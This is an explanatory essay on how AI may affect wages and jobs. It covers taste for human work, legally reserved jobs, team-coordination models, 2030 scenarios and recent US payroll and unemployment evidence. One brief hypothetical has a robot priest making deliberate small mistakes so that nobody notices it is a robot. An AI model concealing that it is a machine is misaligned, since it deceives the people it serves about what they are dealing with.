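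Some experiments suggest the premium can be large. The economists Alex Imas and Kristóf Madarász found that people would pay about twice as much for the same good after learning that a random group of others couldn't buy it, according to Fortune (2026). In later work with Graelin Mandel, Imas found that the premium shrank sharply when AI helped make the product. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Alex Imas*, exclusivity raised bids for human-made art by 44 percent. But these experiments measure what people pay for things others can't have, and handmade pots would lose much of their exclusivity if millions of displaced workers took up pottery.

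Adam Ozimek, in EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, looks at jobs that machines could have taken over long ago. The player piano dates from 1895, yet more than 200,000 Americans now work as musicians or composers, the most since at least 1850. Restaurants have had tablets that take orders and payments for over a decade, and there are still 1.9 million waiters. This is better evidence than the experiments, because customers are spending their own money year after year. However, a reader replied that the number of musicians has grown about two and a half times since 1900 while the population has grown more than four and a half times, which means the number of musicians per person has fallen by almost half.

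Ozimek's other examples include cashiers, shop assistants, travel agents and insurance agents. The jobs he counts total about 12 million, roughly 9 percent of private-sector employment. Many of them probably survive for reasons other than customers' preference for human workers, such as the faults of self-checkout machines. Even if that preference explained all of them, this kind of work would have to grow about elevenfold to employ everyone in the private sector. Including teaching, nursing and therapy, which Imas also expects to be part of a "relational sector", would reduce the growth needed.

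Pay for such work would depend on the share of income people spend on it. Workers now receive about two-thirds of US income. If they all moved into services where customers want a person, their average pay would change as follows.

| Share of income spent on human work | Pay if total income doubles | Pay if it grows fivefold | Pay if it grows twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.15 times today's | 0.38 times | 1.5 times |
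| 20 percent | 0.6 times | 1.5 times | 6 times |
| 40 percent | 1.2 times | 3 times | 12 times |

Tabarrok expects the owners of AI to spend much of their income on human services, which corresponds to the lower rows of the table. A reader of Imas's newsletter expects something closer to the top left, with most people competing to serve the few who can afford them. Ozimek accepts that pay could fall below what people will work for, and proposes a wage subsidy. A subsidy can increase demand for human work only if there is already some demand, and he thinks the human touch guarantees that.

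The preference for human workers may also fade. Korinek and Suh suggest that robots could become hard to distinguish from people. A robot priest might perform the role perfectly, or make small deliberate mistakes so that nobody noticed it was a robot.

### Work that the law reserves

A law can require a human judge in court, a doctor's signature on a prescription or a licensed electrician for rewiring, even where customers would accept a machine. Employers then can't switch to machines when pay rises, so the price of compute no longer limits the wage. The moral decisions that Susskind discusses in *What Will Remain for People to Do* are obvious candidates for such rules.

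Rules that require a human often reserve a decision rather than the hours of work behind it. Suppose a doctor spends 30 minutes on a case, and AI then does everything except a five-minute review and the signature. The law still requires a doctor, but keeping the same number of doctors busy would take six times as many cases. Licences also limit who can do the work, which raises pay only for licence holders.

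Korinek and Suh think such rules could become hard to defend. If AI judges proved much fairer and more consistent than human ones, defendants might object to having a human judge. The cost of keeping people in these jobs would also grow. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that output could rise enormously even if regulation or a taste for human work kept large parts of the economy unautomated. A country could therefore reserve a lot of work for people and still become far richer. But if full automation would make it richer still, the pressure to drop the rules would keep growing.

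### Teams that beat better machines

People may also keep their jobs because of how well they work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models firms that can employ people, copies of an AI system, or both. Workers differ in their skill at each task and in how well they coordinate. Their coordination determines how large a firm can grow before adding workers lowers output per worker.

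In one example, six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. Two coordinators score 1 at both but help teams run smoothly. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores at the two tasks, so it is low if either average is low. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks and so has a competence of 5. An AI system with a competence of about 1.7 matches the average person working alone but not the team, and adding copies of it doesn't help because they all have the same weaknesses.

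When this AI arrives, all 14 people stay employed. But companies can run as many copies of it as they like, and the extra output pushes down the price of what people produce. In units where running one copy costs 1, the coders' and writers' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90, and the coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. If the AI then becomes better than everyone at both tasks but no better at coordinating, everyone still has a job. The coders and writers now earn 0.39, less than a tenth of their original pay, and the coordinators earn 0.48.

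Another of the paper's examples isolates the value of coordination. AI is twice as productive as people at every task, and people will not work for less than 0.6 of the cost of running a copy. Judged on task skills alone, a person is worth half a copy, so nobody would be hired. But people coordinate better, scoring 0.95. Firms stop employing them when

$$\frac{1}{2} + (0.95 - c)\,\ln(1+n) \le 0.6,$$

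where $c$ is the AI's coordination score and $n = 0.5/(1-c) - 1$ is the best size for a firm with no people in it.

| AI's coordination score | Best size of an AI-only firm | Value of a person's better coordination | Person's total value, in copies of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 0.85 | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 0.88 | 3.2 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 4.0 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

Good coordination raises people's pay above the most their task skills alone would earn. But they lose their jobs once the AI scores about 0.88, even though they still coordinate better than it does.

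Job losses can be sudden. In one variation on the first example, the AI's task skills stay fixed while its coordination improves. All twelve coders and writers have jobs until its coordination score reaches about 0.85, when AI-only firms undercut the human firms and all twelve lose their jobs at once. Nobody could have predicted this from the employment level, which had been steady. When people and AI work in the same firms, employment in the model can instead decline gradually.

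AI systems still coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Ord, which implies that doubling the number of AI agents on a job raises output by only about 40 to 60 percent, though this leaves out the value of finishing sooner. They present their results as scenarios rather than forecasts. Their analysis stops when AI first surpasses people at everything, including coordination, and doesn't examine what happens to employment if AI keeps improving.

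### Whose pay these reasons protect

Thompson and colleagues accept that some work may stay human permanently. Nobody would replace athletes, for example, because much of sport's value lies in human struggle and achievement. But they show that an economy could grow indefinitely without automating such work, as long as it isn't a bottleneck. Athletes would keep their jobs, but the demand for them need not raise anyone else's pay. The same is true of what Restrepo calls supplementary work.

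Of these reasons, only the weak-link argument implies good wages for most people without a change in law or taste, because a growing economy needs more and more of the tasks that machines do badly. The argument holds only if those tasks stay hard for machines and displaced workers can learn them. Customers' preferences could also support most people if spending on human services grew large enough. Thompson and colleagues point to good evidence that people spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer, but nobody knows how much of that spending would go to people once machines could provide the same services. Legal protection mainly helps people in the protected occupations. Team production can keep everyone employed, but in the model of Imas and colleagues, pay then falls steeply as AI improves.

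Even weak links may not protect wages if the remaining tasks need little expertise. Thompson and colleagues cite Autor and Thompson's finding that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. They also question the assumption that employers will pay workers the full value of what they add. They warn that workers might receive less if AI made its owners rich enough to dominate politics, and might then need government transfers to maintain their standard of living.

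## What current employment data can tell apart

Total employment has grown in the four years since ChatGPT's release. Many economists infer from this that AI is an ordinary technology, changing jobs at about the pace that computers did. The same growth would also fit the early stage of a much larger change.

### Three futures with the same starting point

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the US economy would look in 2030 if AI had modest, substantial or extreme effects. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September. The institute is part of Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude and sells the kind of AI the paper models. Some of the starting figures also come from records of how people use Claude. But the paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios, and anyone can change the inputs in an online version.

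The model sorts workers into two groups. Managers, professionals, and sales and office workers make up 62 percent of employees, and AI can affect only their "cognitive" tasks. Everyone else, such as electricians and cooks, keeps all their tasks. When AI does a task alone, the pay for it goes to machine owners, but when AI assists, the worker keeps the task and finishes it faster. People who lose cognitive jobs look for new ones, often in the other group, and the search takes time.

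These are the main inputs for 2030.

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect (percent of all paid work) | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Part of that work for which people use AI (percent) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Cost saving where people use it (percent) | 26 | 36 | 55 |
| Part of AI's work that it does alone (percent) | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

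Let $m$ be the share of paid work that AI can affect, $d$ the part of it for which people use AI, $\psi$ the part of AI's work that it does alone, and $\rho$ the number of new human tasks for each automated one. The share of human tasks lost, after counting the new ones, is

$$(1-\rho)\,\psi\,m\,d.$$

In the substantial scenario, people use AI for 40 percent of the 30 percent of work that it can affect, or 12 percent of all work. AI does three-quarters of that alone, which takes 9 percent of work away from people. New tasks replace a quarter of that loss, so people lose a net 6.75 percent of their tasks. The net loss is 1 percent in the modest scenario and 27 percent in the extreme one.

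The last input in the table plays the same role as $h$ in the earlier illustration of new tasks. The modest scenario's value of 0.5 matches Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for 1987 to 2017. In the extreme scenario, AI creates no new tasks for people.

| Outcome at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP (percent above its path without AI) | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
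| GDP growth over the past year (percent) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Labour share (percent) | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Average wage (percent above its path without AI) | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wage in other occupations | 0 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 33.6 |
| Cognitive employment (percent change since mid-2026) | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Unemployment rate, all workers (percent) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
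| Unemployment rate, cognitive workers (percent) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |

In the extreme scenario, workers receive 45 percent of the income in an economy that is a third larger, so their total income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and the owners of capital receive essentially all of the gain. The rise in the average wage also depends on how quickly investors can add machines and computing capacity. If a given rise in returns drew only a third as much new capital as the model assumes, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI instead of 9.7 percent higher.

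All three scenarios start from the same estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of paid work and people used it for a tenth of that work. Both shares then follow S-shaped curves towards their 2030 values. The curves imply the following shares of all paid work done with AI.

| Date | Modest (percent) | Substantial (percent) | Extreme (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
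| Start of 2027 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 17.0 |
| Start of 2030 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 30.0 |

The modest and extreme scenarios are only one percentage point apart at the end of 2026. Korinek and colleagues find that economic outcomes diverge almost entirely after 2027, and conclude that "none of the three can be ruled out." Someone who gave the extreme scenario a one in ten chance before seeing this year's job figures would have little reason to change that estimate afterwards.

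The scenarios agree about 2026 partly because they share a starting point, which is uncertain. The figure of 14 percent comes from data on Claude use in late 2025, and counts as zero any task that few people used Claude for. Korinek and colleagues call it conservative. If people already use AI for much more than 1.4 percent of paid work, the economy is further along one of the steeper curves than the model assumes, and a better measure of present use would help show which curve.

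The model also leaves out robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. In the extreme scenario, workers outside the cognitive occupations earn a third more than they would have without AI, because AI can't do any of their work and it becomes scarce. Capable robots would reduce that gain. The model has no recessions either, so it can't show job losses reducing spending and causing further job losses.

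### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of an early effect on jobs comes from a study of records from the payroll company ADP, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) update in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened*. According to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*, the sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 4 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that AI could help with or take over.

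Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no comparable gap among experienced workers. The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and employment was flat or rising where people use it more as an assistant.

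About half of this 19 percent gap comes from growth in the comparison group, so it doesn't measure the share of jobs lost. Some of that growth may come from young people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. If a graduate who would have become a junior programmer becomes a care worker instead, the exposed group loses a job and the comparison group gains one, which widens the gap without changing total employment.

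Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as patterns, not estimates of what AI has caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the difference in trends began before generative AI spread, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

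Rising interest rates are the main rival explanation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2026 study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations but began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. They argue that interest rates fit this timing better. SIEPR reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, also from 2022. Interest rates do not explain as well why the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates peaked. AI and interest rates may both have contributed, but none of these studies can measure how much each did.

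Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect on unemployment instead. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with graduates in earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees, and found no significant rise in graduate unemployment. A broader rate, which adds people who said they wanted a job but whom the official rate leaves out, was nearly two percentage points higher than the official one but also showed no significant increase in 2026.

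This result is compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment rate can stay flat while fewer young people work in the occupations they trained for. The household survey also has a much smaller sample than the payroll data, so it may not be able to detect a small effect on recent graduates.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has also found little effect. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's October 2026 analysis found no clear link between AI use and employment. The lab's first report, a year earlier, examined the mix of occupations. Its researchers wrote for Brookings that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had barely changed in the 33 months since ChatGPT appeared. Traders Union's *U.S.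 labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* describes similar results for "occupational churn" (shifts between occupations) and for how long people in exposed occupations stay unemployed.

This is strong evidence against mass displacement so far, but shares of the whole workforce are a poor way to detect a change among young workers. If people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations make up 3 percent of all workers and their number falls by 11 percent, the share of the workforce in exposed occupations drops by only about a third of a percentage point.

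Errors in measuring exposure could also hide an effect. Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did then. He thinks AI could do 95 percent of his earlier job there as a junior analyst. But he expects most junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body that hires similar people, to be safer because they spend their time running meetings and building coalitions.

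An exposure score for each occupation would give these two groups of economists the same score. A study that puts many replaceable jobs in its low-exposure group and many safe jobs in its high-exposure group will usually underestimate the difference between replaceable and safe jobs.

### Hires that never happened

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if white-collar employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

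The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" rather than losing their jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, but it barely changed across the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that the gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring.

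The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. The estimate also assumes that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before 2020.

Choosing between the scenarios depends partly on how much of the shortfall AI caused. If private employers have the same mix of jobs as the whole economy, about 62 percent of the 133 million private-sector jobs, or 83 million, are cognitive. In the modest scenario, 0.5 percent of these, or about 400,000, are lost by 2030. If AI caused even a third of the 1.5 million shortfall, its effect is already larger than that. The modest scenario still fits if AI caused almost none of the shortfall.

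When firms hire fewer people than they otherwise would have, gross job gains fall but gross job losses don't change at first, as in the earlier case of the firm that bought software. The missing hires add to losses only once firms stop replacing people who leave.

If ten of an accounting firm's 100 staff leave in a quarter and it hires six, its headcount falls to 96, and statisticians record four gross job losses even if the firm laid nobody off. Charts of job losses, such as ITIF's, therefore don't show the first stage, and counts of AI layoffs, such as The Economist's, don't show either stage.

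The effect is easier to detect in gross job gains, but it is small there too. If the shortfall of 1.5 million grew evenly over the 14 quarters since April 2023, it reduced gross gains by about 107,000 a quarter, or roughly 1.5 percent. That is slightly less than the 1.7 percent by which the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its gross gains for a single quarter in October 2026.

Even a much larger effect could be hard to spot. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent in three and a half years, which is about 3.2 million private-sector jobs, or 230,000 a quarter. If all of these appeared as gross job losses, quarterly losses would be about 3 percent higher. Losses changed by almost three times as much between the second and fourth quarters of 2025.

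### Lower pay instead of fewer jobs

When demand for a group of workers falls, employers can cut pay or jobs. In the three scenarios, pay in cognitive occupations moves halfway each year toward the level at which everyone would find work. Korinek and colleagues say that economists don't agree on this speed, so they also ran the extreme scenario with other speeds.

| Speed at which cognitive pay adjusts | Cognitive wage (percent, compared with no AI) | Cognitive employment (percent change since mid-2026) | Unemployment rate, cognitive workers (percent) | Unemployment rate, all workers (percent) |
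|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −42.2 | −1.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Half the gap each year | −11.5 | −21.5 | 17.9 | 11.9 |
| A tenth of the gap each year | +2.8 | −28.5 | 24.0 | 15.2 |

AI takes over the same tasks in every row. In the first row, cognitive workers earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI, but unemployment is below its normal rate of 3.8 percent, so the labour market would look very healthy from job figures alone. This row is an extreme case, because real wages usually fall slowly for people who keep their jobs. But pay can drop immediately for people who change jobs, so some of the damage from AI would probably show up in wages.

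Evidence on pay so far is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has adjusted but base pay mostly hasn't, though base pay excludes bonuses and shares. Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, find the opposite in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of Claude use to identify the most exposed. After 2023, real wage growth in those occupations was 6.7 percent lower, with no detectable effect on employment. They estimate the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

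Edlich and Slok infer that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. But the effect was largest for service workers, at 24.3 percent, and was not significant for top earners. This is odd for a technology that people use mostly for office work. Pay for low-wage workers had risen unusually fast during the labour shortages that followed the pandemic, and the end of those shortages could also have slowed its growth.

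Employment can also mislead in the other direction. *The Wall Street Journal* asked 16 economists about AI's effect on jobs. Five expected a net loss, eight expected no change and two expected growth. Chandar, who also worked on the payroll study, was one of the five. He explains in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that he thinks AI will, over about 50 years, make many people rich enough to choose not to work, through income from capital or government payments.

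Chandar points out that most households today can't get by without pay. If the value of their work fell, most people would accept lower wages or different hours before they gave up working. Employment could therefore hold steady while workers became poorer, and it could also fall because they had become richer. So even an accurate count of jobs is a poor measure of how well people are doing.

### Better things to measure

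Researchers have started to build faster indicators. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) considers existing statistics too slow to guide decisions about AI, so in June 2026 it launched a set of dashboards, one of which updates the payroll results every month. Most of the new measures still concern employment. Five other measures would do more to separate the scenarios, or to show whether new jobs are making up for lost ones.

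Comparing wages with the cost of having AI do the same work would probably give the earliest warning. Suppose a bookkeeper earns 30 dollars an hour, and AI can do an hour of the same work for 5 dollars of compute plus 15 minutes of someone's checking. The formula for the wage ceiling gives $5/(1-0.25)$, or about 6.67 dollars. If AI could do the whole job to the same standard, the bookkeeper's pay or job would be at risk even if the number of bookkeepers hadn't changed yet. Researchers could estimate the share of all working hours where the ceiling is below the wage, and track it over time. This share should rise before employment falls, because employers need time to reorganise. Judging whether the AI's work is as good is difficult, and requires careful tests on realistic jobs rather than benchmark scores.

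The labour share falls when workers lose pay and when they lose jobs, so it depends less than employment does on whether employers cut wages or jobs. In the substantial scenario it drops by four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as in the four decades after 1980. A fall that fast would be hard to reconcile with the modest scenario. But the labour share can also fall because profits rise for other reasons, or while wages are growing, as Autor and Kausik argue. It also doesn't show losses within the workforce. In the extreme scenario, total labour income barely changes, but people in cognitive occupations together earn 31 percent less than they would have without AI.

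How long displaced workers take to find new jobs shows how easily the rest of the economy can absorb them. A normal job search takes about three months. Korinek and colleagues assume that switching occupations becomes harder in the more disruptive scenarios. Under the conversion they apply to survey answers, the substantial scenario corresponds to a search of about six months and the extreme one to about 13 months. The median answer in their August 2026 survey of 10,980 US adults was about eight months.

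Such a measure has to include people who never got a first job. The dashboard for the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims, which provide timely data on people who have lost jobs. But a graduate who has never worked usually can't claim, so if AI mainly reduces entry-level hiring, claims will miss many of the people it affects.

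Comparing workers' pay before and after a move would directly test whether new jobs are as good as the lost ones. Korinek and colleagues cite studies of past job losses in which displaced workers who found new work earned 10 to 20 percent less, with the losses mainly among those who changed occupation. Gross job flows would count such a move as one loss and one gain. The model of the three scenarios also leaves out this pay loss, since anyone who changes group immediately earns the same as everyone else there. US employers already report each worker's quarterly pay to state unemployment insurance offices, so researchers with access to those records can follow people from job to job instead of following workplaces.

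The share of new tasks that goes to people bears most directly on the churn argument's unstated premise. In the scenarios, people get one new task for every two that machines take over, one for every four, or none. No official statistic measures this share, since the Census Bureau asks about new tasks but not about who does them.

New job titles can't fill the gap. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* explains that standard data often do a poor job of capturing the jobs that new technologies create. A list of job titles also leaves out any new task that went to machines from the start. Surveys could ask firms to name the tasks they have added in the past year and estimate how many hours people spend on each. They would need to ask about the same tasks again a few years later, because machines may take over tasks that people do at first.
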